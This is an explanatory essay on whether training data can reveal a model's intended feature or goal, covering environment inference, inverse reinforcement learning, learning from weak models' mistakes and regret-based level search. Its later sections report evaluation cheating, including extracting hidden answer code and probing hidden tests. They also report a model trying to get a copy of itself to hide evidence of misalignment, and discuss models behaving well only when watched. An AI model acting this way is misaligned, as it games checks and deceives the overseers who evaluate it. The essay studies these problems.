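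A reference model that follows colour will therefore get the same 1,500 images wrong whichever history is true. A method that uses those mistakes to discard colour will discard it in both cases, even though the designers wanted colour in one of them. For example, a system that reads traffic lights should go by colour, even if arrows happen to be more common among the green lights in its training data.

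### Why the example generalises

Lin and colleagues define the invariant features as the direct causes of the label. The label depends on these causes in the same way even when someone intervenes on other parts of the system. According to their Theorem 1, if pooled data contain both invariant and spurious features, a different process in which at least one of those spurious features is invariant could have produced exactly the same distribution of inputs and labels.

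The proof uses the fact that one can generate several related quantities in any order. For the digits,

P(shape, colour, label) = P(colour) × P(label | colour) × P(shape | label, colour)

Suppose shape is the intended feature. The rival process first draws a colour at its overall frequency. It then draws a label with the probability it has among pooled images of that colour, and a shape with the probability it has among images with that colour and label. The result has the same distribution as the original data, but the label now depends directly on colour. If there are several intended features, the proof replaces only one of them with the spurious ones.

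The proof covers only the pooled distribution, but it is easy to add environments to it. The last step can draw shapes somewhat differently in each environment, as long as the differences cancel out when the environments are pooled. The relation between colour and label then stays the same across environments, while the relation between shape and label varies.

Pezeshki and colleagues accept that the result applies to XRM. They also point out that designers cannot easily check whether a method has inferred suitable environments. In suitable environments, once the intended feature is known, the environment gives no further information about the label. Designers cannot test this without knowing the intended feature, which is what they were trying to find.

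Methods like EIIL assign each example to an environment separately, so the assignment can encode the label itself, as the split into high and low digits does. Lin and colleagues identified this further problem and proved that, in their framework, a search with this much freedom will fail to recover all the intended features.

### The same methods with the roles reversed

Lin and colleagues created both versions of the coloured digits and trained the same existing methods on each. In the test images, the spurious cue matched the label only 10% of the time.

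| Method | Test accuracy, shape intended | Test accuracy, colour intended |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the intended feature alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| Invariant learning with known environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |

Ordinary training relied mainly on colour in both versions, and EIIL relied mainly on shape. Only invariant learning with known environments did well in both, because it had the information that pooling removes. Accuracy on the training data barely changed between the two versions, so the reversal could not be seen from it. It was 72.5% and 74.0% for EIIL, and 86.4% and 86.3% for ordinary training.

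A designer who thought the two versions equally likely could expect 47.3% accuracy from ordinary training and 42.5% from EIIL, compared with 50% from random guessing.

Pezeshki and colleagues ran a larger version of this test, in which they varied both which feature was intended and which one predicted the label better. They followed XRM with Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group training:

| Pooled training data | Intended feature | Ordinary training | XRM |
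|---|---|---|---|
| Shape matches 75%, colour 85% | Shape | 37% | 71% |
| Shape matches 75%, colour 85% | Colour | 85% | 57% |
| Shape matches 85%, colour 75% | Shape | 67% | 82% |
| Shape matches 85%, colour 75% | Colour | 75% | 40% |

XRM beat ordinary training whenever shape was the intended feature and lost to it whenever colour was, regardless of which feature was the better predictor. This happened because networks learn colour faster. Across all four versions, ordinary training averaged 66% and XRM 62.5%. Pezeshki and colleagues conclude that a designer cannot choose between the two methods from training data alone. They recommend XRM for problems where the designer wants the model to ignore the feature it learns fastest.

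The other methods that learn from mistakes also assume, in some form, that a network should not use whatever it learns most easily. Lin and colleagues accept such assumptions, since every method needs one, but ask researchers to state them explicitly.

### Does it help to know which feature is stronger?

The feature a network learns most easily is not always the one that best predicts the label. In Waterbirds, the network learns the background first, even though the bird predicts the label better.

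Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment in which each feature was a single number and neither was obviously harder to learn. The spurious cue was stronger in one half of the training period than in the other. In three of their tests, the intended feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the cue matched it about 85%, 90% or 95% of the time on average. EIIL did harm when the cue was weaker than the intended feature and helped most when the cue was stronger. With the cue at 85%, EIIL's accuracy in the worst of four test conditions was 16.8%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training. With the cue at 90%, EIIL scored 46.7% and ordinary training 42.0%, and with the cue at 95%, they scored 53.8% and 23.4%.

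This suggests that an assumption about strength might restore identifiability. In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) tried to base a guarantee on such an assumption. They study graphs, which are networks of nodes and links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. One part of each graph has a stable relation to the graph's class, while another part is only spuriously related to it.

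They make two assumptions about the training environments. The first, variation sufficiency, is that each spurious part's relation to the label differs between at least two environments, while the intended part's relation to the label stays the same. Invariant learning already depends on this condition.

Chen and colleagues explain the other assumption, variation consistency, as requiring the same part to be the better predictor in every environment. Suppose instead that the intended part matches the label 80% of the time everywhere, while the spurious part matches it 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in another. If the data pools these two environments equally, both parts match the label 80% of the time, and swapping their roles changes nothing. Chen and colleagues' formal statement of the assumption is weaker and requires only that the two parts never tie within an environment.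 This example meets that condition, so ruling it out requires the consistent ordering.

The numbers in Lin and colleagues' counterexample do not support Chen and colleagues' claim that variation consistency resolves it. If shape is intended, colour matches the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two environments, compared with 75% for shape in both. If colour is intended, it matches 85% of the time in both, compared with 80% and 70% for shape. Both cases satisfy variation consistency because colour is the better predictor in every environment. They also produce the same pooled data, so a method that receives only those data has no basis for treating them differently.

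Even if one type of feature, spurious or intended, were always the stronger predictor, the designer would need to know which type it was to identify the intended feature in this example. Colour is the stronger predictor here, so it would be the spurious cue if spurious cues were always stronger and the intended feature if intended features were.

Chen and colleagues' own method, GALA, is meant to work in both directions without being told which applies. It trains an ordinary reference model, separates the graphs the model got right from those it got wrong, and looks for the part that graphs of the same class share across the two sets. But the theorem behind GALA further requires that the spurious parts in the two sets have nothing in common beyond what the label explains. Whether a split meets this condition depends on which part is spurious, so the theorem assumes some of what the designer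 wants to find out. It also assumes that the size of the intended part is known.

GALA nevertheless beat ordinary training in experiments. On two artificial data sets where the spurious part was the stronger predictor, it reached 76.4% and 72.5% accuracy, compared with 51.4% and 42.7% for ordinary training. On two where the intended part was stronger, it reached 84.3% and 83.7%, compared with 77.3% and 75.7%. However, no two of these four data sets had the same pooled distribution with the roles of the intended and spurious parts reversed, so the experiment didn't include the case that Lin and colleagues proved impossible. On six collections of drug data, GALA's advantage ranged from 0.8 to 3.8 points.

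### What an ordering would mean for goals

Chen and colleagues do not discuss agents, so applying their assumptions to goals is an inference. A consistent ordering would mean that the proxy goal predicts reward better than the intended goal in every training setting, or worse in every one. CoinRun satisfies neither of their assumptions, because the two goals predict reward equally well on every training level.

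When the intended goal and a proxy favor different behavior during training and the reward is correct, the intended goal accounts for all the reward, and no proxy can do better. The intended goal was therefore identifiable from the training data of Shah and colleagues' agent, which still collected shields at the expense of apples.

A proxy can predict reward better than the intended cue when people assign the reward and make systematic mistakes. Suppose that raters cannot check an assistant's answers and tend to reward the ones that sound confident. Sounding confident may then predict reward better than being correct, and a rule that keeps the best predictor will keep the proxy. The designer cannot tell from the rewards alone whether the raters were right, and would need an independent way to check their judgments.

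The assumption that the unwanted goal is easier to learn has a similar weakness. It fits CoinRun, where "go right" is simpler than "get the coin". But if the intended goal is to answer honestly and the unwanted goal is to answer honestly except when nobody can check, the unwanted goal is more complicated. Training that steers an agent away from whatever it learns first could then steer it away from honesty, just as EIIL steered the classifier away from colour when colour was the intended cue.

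### Inferring goals from behaviour

Researchers who try to work out what people want from what they do face a related problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system observes a person's behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. People do not always act in their own interest, so the system has to infer two things at once: the reward function R and the planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's skills and biases. The observed policy π satisfies

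p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows a person's whole policy π and exactly how the world responds to every action. Even then, the person's behaviour is compatible with any reward function R, because there is a planner that ignores R and produces π.

Other explanations are less trivial but equally hard to rule out. In one, the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and their planner always picks the largest immediate reward. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pick the smallest reward produces the same behaviour. For example, someone who keeps losing at chess may be a weak player trying to win or a skilled player losing on purpose.

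For a system meant to help a person, regret is the amount by which its policy falls short of the best policy for that person's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the system follows, some possible reward function would make its regret at least half as large as the worst regret any policy could have. Every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour, so observing that behaviour cannot rule this one out.

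Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Any pair that reproduces the behaviour must contain roughly as much information as the policy itself. The empty explanations add very little to that, whereas a realistic account of someone's desires and biases adds much more. Reversing the signs in the realistic account also gives the opposite reward function and adds almost no length. These arguments depend partly on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could design a language in which the conclusion is false.

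A preference for simplicity does no better with the coloured digits, since it favours colour whether or not colour is intended. The methods that learn from mistakes favour the more complex cue, so they fail when colour is intended.

But the two impossibility results start from different assumptions. Lin and colleagues assume the observer has no record of the environments, though in their example such a record would be enough to find the intended feature. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows everything about the person's behaviour, and show that watching the person in more environments does not necessarily help.

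They distinguish their problem from two milder ambiguities in inferring rewards. The first is harmless, because adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change which behaviour is best. The second is that the same behaviour may be best under two different reward functions in one world. An observer can resolve this by watching an agent that acts optimally in a wide enough range of worlds, much as moving the coin separates the two goals in CoinRun.

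That solution depends on the agent acting optimally. If we don't know how competent the agent is, one that runs past the coin might be pursuing the wall, or it might be pursuing the coin but be bad at recognizing it. Langosco and colleagues' test for goal-directed behaviour also depends on an assumption about how an agent with a given goal would act.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what a person wants requires normative assumptions, meaning judgements about rewards or planners that cannot come from observation. They note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, and take this as a sign that people share many of these assumptions.

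Designers are in a better position in one respect, because they don't have to infer their own intended goal from behaviour. They need to know whether the trained agent has adopted it. The missing information in Lin and colleagues' example is also an ordinary fact, such as which country a photograph came from. But such facts show only which features are stable, so they don't help against an unwanted feature that is also stable.

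### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 shows that no method works for every process that could have produced the data. But a designer faces only one process, and two processes can fit the data equally well without being equally plausible.

Based on Lin and colleagues' scores for the coloured digits, a designer should expect higher accuracy from EIIL than from ordinary training if they are more than about 54% confident that shape is the intended cue. With Pezeshki and colleagues' scores, the threshold for XRM is about 45% when colour is the better predictor and 70% when shape is. The theorem implies that the designer cannot estimate this probability from the pooled data, but they may have other grounds for estimating it.

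Knowing how the labels arose is often enough to identify the intended cue. For Waterbirds, the theorem implies that some process in which the background determines the label would produce the same data, but anyone who knows how Sagawa and colleagues made the pictures would dismiss that process.

Results on the standard benchmarks are poor evidence about how often the easily learned feature is the unwanted one. Researchers generally chose these benchmarks because they already knew of a cue in them that misleads networks.

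Lin and colleagues also tried EIIL on more natural changes between training and test data, with mixed results. EIIL raised test accuracy from 58.3% to 64.8% on classifying land cover from satellite measurements, with training data from outside Africa and test data from within it. Lin and colleagues suspect that its reference model had learned the spurious features, as the method requires. But EIIL roughly doubled the average squared error, from 0.48 to 0.96, when the task was to predict the prices of houses built after 1950 from those of older houses.

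## Do mistakes stay informative as models become more capable?

On the land-cover data, EIIL probably helped because its reference model made informative mistakes. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones may have little to do with the cue it relies on. Mistakes can stop being informative in four ways. The model may memorize the exceptions to its rule. The exceptions may be too rare to stand out from wrongly labelled examples. Whoever scores the model may be fooled in the cases that matter. Or the model may recognize that it is in training and behave as intended for that reason, leaving no mistakes to study.

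When a strong model memorizes its training data and so makes too few mistakes, researchers can use the mistakes of a deliberately weak reference model instead. This works fairly well, but only for cues that the weak model can pick up.

### Memorized exceptions

A network that memorizes the exceptions makes no training mistakes on them. The ordinary Waterbirds classifier got every training image right, so its list of mistakes would have been empty. Early stopping avoids this only if it is timed well. According to Pezeshki and colleagues, earlier methods reached at most 79% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with an exactly timed stop, and 68% without one.

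XRM instead checks each example with a network that has not trained on it. In CIFAR-10, it picked out unusual planes and deer that the networks classified correctly only when they had trained on those images, so a list of mistakes on training data would have left them out.

Holding examples out does not create exceptions, though, so it would not help in CoinRun, where no training level contradicts "go right". With language models, it is also hard to be sure an example is new, because it may have appeared in the text used for pretraining (the first, general stage of training). A network also gets more held-out exceptions right as it learns more of the intended feature, so XRM makes its networks worse on purpose.

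### Ten cases in a million

Exceptions can also be so rare that other errors drown them out. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a model trains on 1,000,000 episodes, each with a label that gives the right one of two actions. The proxy goal and the intended goal call for different actions in only 10 episodes, and a random 1% of the labels are wrong. A model that follows the proxy perfectly will disagree with the labels about 10,010 times:

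| | Episodes | Apparent mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy and intended goal agree | 999,990 | About 10,000, all due to wrong labels |
| Proxy and intended goal differ | 10 | About 10, all real |

About 99.9% of the apparent mistakes are label noise. Someone who read 100 of them chosen at random would have roughly a 9% chance of seeing at least one that reveals the proxy.

Giving mistakes extra weight doesn't help much here. Repeating each mistake 99 times gives the wrong labels as much total weight as the right ones, so repeating them more would train the model to take the wrong action in ordinary episodes. Even with 99 repeats, the ten informative episodes have only about 0.05% of the total weight. Training that stops within 1% of the best attainable score could still fail to fit them.

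Greater capability does not change these proportions. It removes mistakes caused by lack of skill, but the answers of a model that follows the proxy perfectly still differ from every wrong label in the ordinary episodes. The model's confidence doesn't separate the two kinds of mistake either, since it may be equally high in both. Pezeshki and colleagues mention CrossSplit, a method for training on noisy data that treats confident mistakes on held-out examples as signs of a wrong label. XRM treats the same kind of mistake as a sign that the example is an exception to a spurious rule. The first interpretation calls for distrusting the label and the second for giving it more weight, but the mistake alone does not show which is correct.

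A designer could try to separate real exceptions from random labelling errors by looking for clusters among the mistakes, since only the real exceptions should have something in common. But the clustering tool that Delzer and Bender tried had trouble with very small groups, so it might miss ten episodes among ten thousand.

In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) showed in a language experiment that the signal from mistakes can run out when a spurious cue is almost always right. They took 20,000 examples from MultiNLI and put a digit in front of one sentence in each. The digit indicated the correct answer in a chosen share of the examples and a wrong answer in the rest. Their method, which trains a model on the mistakes of a weaker one, lost accuracy more slowly than ordinary training once the digit was right at least 60% of the time. Its accuracy also fell as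 the share approached 100%, because the digit was wrong in very few examples.

### When the evaluators are fooled

Labelling errors do the most damage in cases where the intended goal and the proxy goal favour different behaviour. This is an inference from how the methods work, and none of the classifier studies described so far tested it. Suppose a coding agent is meant to repair faulty programs, but its proxy goal is to make the tests pass. The two goals differ when a patch passes the tests without repairing the fault, and when a correct repair fails because a test is wrong. If the score depends only on the tests, an agent pursuing the proxy goal gets full marks in both cases.

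In 1,000 such cases, a reference model that always follows the proxy makes no apparent mistakes, so the method gives no case extra weight. A reference model that pursues the intended goal in 300 of them makes 300 apparent mistakes. If the final model trains on each of those 300 cases five times, it trains on 2,200 examples that favour the proxy instead of 1,000, so the method pushes training towards the proxy it was supposed to remove.

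The method could still work if evaluators are fooled only some of the time. If they see through the proxy in 200 of the 1,000 cases, a reference model that follows only the proxy makes 200 mistakes, and repeating each of these five times gives them more weight than the other 800 cases. But a capable model can also fit these labels by learning which cases the evaluators see through, behaving as intended in those, and following the proxy in the rest. This policy gets every label right, so a list of mistakes cannot be used to distinguish what is true from what the evaluators believe.

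### Scoring a model that cheats

Even with automatic tests, deciding what counts as a mistake takes judgement. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in June 2026 when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

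The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model did the same things in each case. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

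METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. Someone has to decide what those constraints are, and METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Discarding the cheating attempts doesn't avoid the decision, because it leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data.

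Designers using a method that learns from mistakes would face the same choice about how to count a successful cheat. If they count it as correct, it never appears on the list of mistakes. They can count it as wrong only if someone has already recognized the unwanted behaviour, and then they no longer need the list to discover it.

Other tasks have no automatic test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes an update in which METR added more open-ended work. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the only record of their mistakes is the expert opinion of METR's staff, who considered none of the evaluations useful.

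### No mistakes to study

A model that can tell when it is being trained may behave as intended during training and pursue something else when it believes nobody is checking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that designers see a 60% chance that training has produced the intended goal, a 30% chance that it has produced a proxy the model follows openly, and a 10% chance that it has produced a proxy the model hides whenever someone might be watching. If the tests would certainly catch the open proxy, a clean record rules it out. The chance of the intended goal then rises to about 86%, but the chance of the hidden proxy also rises, to about 14%. The odds of the intended goal against the hidden proxy stay at 6 to 1, because both would produce a clean record.

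Held-out examples do not help with this, since the model can treat a held-out test as one more occasion when someone is watching.

For this reason, METR found the visible faults of GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring. OpenAI had detected and reported them, which suggested to METR that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies, such as a model pretending to share its developers' aims. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. METR had seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

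None of this shows that GPT-5.6 Sol was hiding a goal. METR adds that tests before release cannot establish whether a model is only getting better at evading monitors, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

Later results can be interpreted in the same two ways. *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* (UA.News), citing TechCrunch, reports that the startup Gray Swan measured how often models exploited gaps in a scoring system across 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The low rate may mean that GPT-6.2 Astra nearly always does the task as intended, or that it has become good at recognizing such tests.

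### Deliberately weak reference models

If a capable model makes too few useful mistakes, designers can study a less capable one instead. Sanh and colleagues used a small reference model, while *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) used a full-sized one trained on very little data.

Sanh and colleagues used a small model with 4 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and a main model, BERT-base, with 110 million. After ordinary training on MultiNLI, the small model reached 67% accuracy and BERT-base reached 84%. The researchers then froze the small model and trained a new copy of BERT-base alongside it, adding together the two models' scores for each answer.

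The effect is easiest to see with only two possible answers. If w and m are the scores that the weak and main models give the correct answer, their loss pushes the main model to raise its score with a force of

1 − σ(m + w)

where σ converts a score into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50% and 4 becomes about 98%. Suppose the main model is undecided (m = 0). The force is 0.02 if the weak model is confidently right (w = 4), 0.5 if it is undecided, and 0.98 if it is confidently wrong (w = −4). A confident mistake therefore has about 55 times as much influence as a confident correct answer. After training, the main model works alone.

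Sanh and colleagues also sorted 1,000 of the small model's most confident errors by hand. In 43% of them, the model wrongly predicted a contradiction when the second sentence contained a negation. In another 43%, it wrongly predicted that the second sentence followed from the first when the two shared at least five words. Researchers had already documented both cues. Sanh and colleagues came closest to finding a cue nobody had named when they noticed that words like "dull" and "boring" often went with a prediction of contradiction, but they left this for future work.

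They measured the effect on the main model with HANS, a test set of sentence pairs in which the two sentences always share most of their words. The second sentence follows from the first in half of the pairs, but not in the rest, such as "a cat caught a mouse" and "a mouse caught a cat".

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, second sentence follows | HANS, second sentence does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
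| Small reference model | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| BERT-base, ordinary training | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| BERT-base, trained on the small model's mistakes | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% |

Accuracy rose by almost 30 points on one half of HANS but fell by 17 on the other, so the average rose from 62.4% to 68.8%. Some of the improvement came from the model answering "does not follow" more often, whether or not that was right.

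On a question-answering task, the method's score rose by about one point on one set of misleading passages and fell by more than five on ordinary ones. Sanh and colleagues suspect that the small model had picked up more useful information in this task, so removing everything it had learned hurt performance. Adding some ordinary training back in improved results on both kinds of passage.

They then tested larger, less weak reference models. As the reference model grew, the main model did better on the pairs that contradict the word-overlap rule, but its ordinary accuracy eventually collapsed. With a reference model of 41.4 million parameters, the main model scored 97% on those pairs, 3% on the other half of HANS and 28% on MultiNLI, where guessing among three answers would give about 33%. A better reference model is confidently right more often, so the examples it gets right lose their influence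 and its few mistakes dominate the main model's training. A designer would notice such a collapse in ordinary accuracy, but couldn't use that measure to tell which smaller size is best.

Utama and colleagues trained their reference model on only 2,000 of MultiNLI's 392,000 examples, going over them three times. The model then scored the examples it had not seen, which also avoids memorization. They chose the amount of training using two rules that need no group labels. The model had to get 60% to 70% of the unseen examples right and give more than 90% of its answers with over 90% confidence. They based these rules on experiments with an artificial cue, so the rules rely on real cues behaving similarly.

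Utama and colleagues used the reference model's output in three existing training methods. Accuracy on HANS rose from 61.5% to between 67.7% and 68.6%, close to the 67.9% to 69.2% reached when researchers designed the same methods to target word overlap. They also tried one of the methods on four other data sets for the same task. Compared with ordinary training, the version that targeted word overlap did slightly worse on two of them, while the version that used the reference model did better on all four, by 1.1 points on average. This is modest evidence that a method that targets no particular cue can do less harm to performance on other data sets than one that targets a single known cue.

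### Would a strong model rely on the same cues?

A weak model's mistakes are useful only if the strong model would otherwise depend on the same cues. BERT-base did depend on word overlap, scoring 26.7% on pairs where that cue points to the wrong answer, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Training it on the weak model's mistakes roughly doubled its score.

Utama and colleagues also trained ten reference models to see whether they relied on the same cues each time. The models scored 79% to 85% on examples that word overlap alone could solve and 56% to 59% on the rest. They scored 72% to 77% on examples solvable from the second sentence alone and 48% to 50% on the rest. Reliance on both cues was stable, apart from one rare run that failed to learn the task. But people already knew about both cues, and Utama and colleagues acknowledge that the check required this knowledge.

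Both studies withheld a known cue from the method and then tested whether the method had dealt with it. The results are reasonable evidence that weak models can expose simple cues without anyone pointing them out, but they provide little evidence about cues that only a strong model can use. A model with 4 million parameters could not have extracted the hidden source code that GPT-5.6 Sol found. It would have failed the same task because it couldn't write the program, and a second model trained on those failures would not have learned to avoid the hidden code.

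The same limit applies to predicting what an evaluator will accept and to recognizing a test. A weak model's faults are easier to see because it is less able to hide a proxy goal, but a stronger model may have different faults. Research on weak-to-strong generalization, where a strong model learns from a weaker one's labels, uses the weak model as a teacher and not as a source of mistakes to avoid.

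### Does scale remove the problem?

Designers would need these methods less if models stopped relying on spurious cues as they grew larger. Some AI safety researchers argue that more size and data will not be enough as long as models learn by minimizing average error on a fixed dataset. They call the problem causal confusion, meaning that a model is mistaken about what causes what.

In the cow photographs, a green background indicated a cow with probability 0.8 in one country and 0.9 in the other. In an equal mixture of the two, the probability is 0.85. Millions more photographs would make that estimate more precise, but it would remain wrong in both countries, and further off in a third where the probability is 0.5. Adding photographs from the third country would change the average but still not make it right everywhere. To correct the error, designers would need training data that match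 the conditions of use, or a record of where each photograph came from.

The concern is greater when a model that has learned by prediction starts to act, because a cue can predict something without causing it. Grass helps to predict cows, for example, but planting grass does not produce them. Like Shah and colleagues' tree-chopping agent, the model can also create situations that its training data never contained, perhaps too quickly for further training to correct it.

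The argument depends on the intended feature leaving some doubt about the answer. If the animal is clearly visible, a good enough model can identify it without the background, so the grass doesn't help. Those who expect causal confusion to persist point out that large models work with incomplete information and can't reduce their training error to zero, so a spurious cue can still improve their predictions. A capable model might reduce the problem by inferring the country from other details in the photograph, which would recover some of the information that pooling removed.

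Others expect scale to help more directly. Human writing contains many explanations of cause and effect, and a correct explanation may account for an enormous amount of text more compactly than many shallow rules would. Those who worry about causal confusion consider this plausible but speculative. They think the most important open question is whether fine-tuning, a shorter training stage after pretraining, can override the spurious cues a model has already learned.

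Sanh and colleagues' results give the optimists some support. On the pairs that contradict the word-overlap rule, accuracy rose from 0.4% for a model with 4 million parameters to 26.7% for one with 110 million. But the larger model still got most of these pairs wrong. The comparison also covers only one cue and two models that are tiny by 2026 standards, so it can't show whether the trend continues in current systems.

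Pezeshki and colleagues also cite a finding that retraining only the last layer of a deep network on a small set of examples with human-annotated environments is enough to reach some of the best worst-group accuracies. This result supports both sides. It suggests that the network had already learned the intended feature but gave it too little weight, yet someone still had to supply information about which feature to use.

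The recent tests of cheating are also evidence against the idea that capability alone removes proxy goals. METR found its highest detected rate in a model it judged roughly state of the art, and Gray Swan's rates for two recent models differed by a factor of almost 80. Neither result isolates the effect of scale, and cheating differs from causal confusion because a model may exploit a test even when it can correctly identify what its designers intended. A more capable model may be better at recognizing a cow without grass, but it can also more easily work out how evaluators assign its score.

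## Can searching for failures expose an agent's proxy goal?

Methods that learn from mistakes can use only the exceptions already in a data set. Designers who train an agent in a simulator can also create new situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose searching for levels where the agent earns much less reward than it could. An agent with a proxy goal should do badly on levels where the proxy and the intended goal require different behaviour, so the search may find such levels even if nobody knows what the proxy is.

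### Moving the coin

Earlier experiments tested whether distinguishing levels help when researchers supply them by hand. Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Placing the coin randomly in only 2% of levels made an agent much more likely to go for it, and larger shares helped more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later wrote that 2% "prevents" the failure, which is a stronger claim than Langosco and colleagues made.

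Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position across all the training levels, but only within the rightmost 20% of each. On average over 10 training runs, the agents also collected coins placed anywhere else in a level. Even within this narrow range, the coin would have been short of the far end in most training levels, so running to the end no longer reliably earned the reward.

A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues gave a less encouraging result. A mouse had to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner during the original training. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner and enlarged the region step by step. The mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. The amount of variety an agent needs therefore depends on the task.

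### Average return and worst regret

An agent's return on a level is the total reward it collects there, with later rewards counting slightly less. Its regret is the amount by which it falls short:

regret = best achievable return on the level − the agent's return on the level

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent earns a return of 1 for reaching the cheese in each of 1,000 mazes. The cheese is in the top left corner in 990 mazes and somewhere else in the other 10. One policy always goes to the corner and stays there. Another heads for the cheese but gets lost 2% of the time.

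| Policy | Return, cheese in corner | Return, cheese elsewhere | Average return | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the corner | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Go to the cheese, with some errors | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The policy with the wrong goal performs slightly better in the common mazes, so training for the highest average return favours it. Minimizing the worst-case regret instead favours the policy with the right goal.

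Theorem 1 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues generalizes the first half of this example. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment. Returns run from 0 to 1, and following the proxy can lower the return by more than C on each distinguishing level. If training stops anywhere within ε of the best average return, and α is no larger than ε, it may produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly. After deployment, that policy falls short of the best average return by more than β × C. With β at 90% and C at 0.5, the shortfall is more than 0.45. The theorem shows that this can happen but not how likely it is, because that depends on inductive bias, which the theorem leaves out.

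Theorem 2 covers minimax regret, which means choosing the policy whose worst regret is as small as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can see the whole level, so a single policy could in principle act optimally on every level and have no regret. A policy within ε of that ideal has a regret of at most ε on every level, so its average return is within ε of the best on whatever mix of levels it meets after deployment. The corner policy has a regret of 1 on some levels, which rules it out no matter how rare those levels are.

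The proof does not refer to the proxy, so nobody has to identify it. But the guarantee requires good performance on every level, including those where no proxy is involved. Getting within 1% of the best return on every level is much harder than getting within 1% on average, and the theorem does not show that any training method can do it.

Minimizing regret also works better than maximizing the worst return. If walls enclose the cheese in one maze, every policy gets a return of 0 there, so all policies have the same worst return and maximizing it can't distinguish between them. Regret in that maze is also 0, because no policy could do better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried searching for low returns instead of high regret. In most runs of one maze task, about 80% of the levels the search kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the ordinary mazes they generated. The agents trained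 this way performed badly even on ordinary levels.

The guarantee weakens if the agent cannot see everything that matters. Suppose a reward lies behind one of two closed doors and the agent has a single try. Choosing at random gives an average regret of 0.5, and no policy can get below that for both doors. The worst regret over all levels therefore cannot fall below 0.5, so a proxy goal with a regret of only 0.4 on other levels may survive. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refined rule that would then reduce regret on the remaining levels.

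### Three maze tasks

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea on three tasks in small grid mazes. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tested shares of 0% and 100%. Their baseline was domain randomization, the standard method of training on levels drawn at random from a fixed mix.

| Task | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share at which domain randomization worked |
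|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese somewhere else | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in distinguishing levels. They had therefore learned the wrong goal rather than failed to learn the task.

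The alternative methods add an adversary, a program that chooses training levels where the agent's regret appears high. Researchers call this approach unsupervised environment design, where "environment" means the simulated world, not a portion of the data. In one version, prioritized level replay, the adversary draws new levels from the same mix as domain randomization, estimates the agent's regret on each, and stores the levels with the highest estimates to use in training. A more flexible version, ACCEL, also alters copies of stored levels, for example by moving walls or the mouse's starting position, and keeps the copies that produce high regret. In the main experiments, none of these alterations could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

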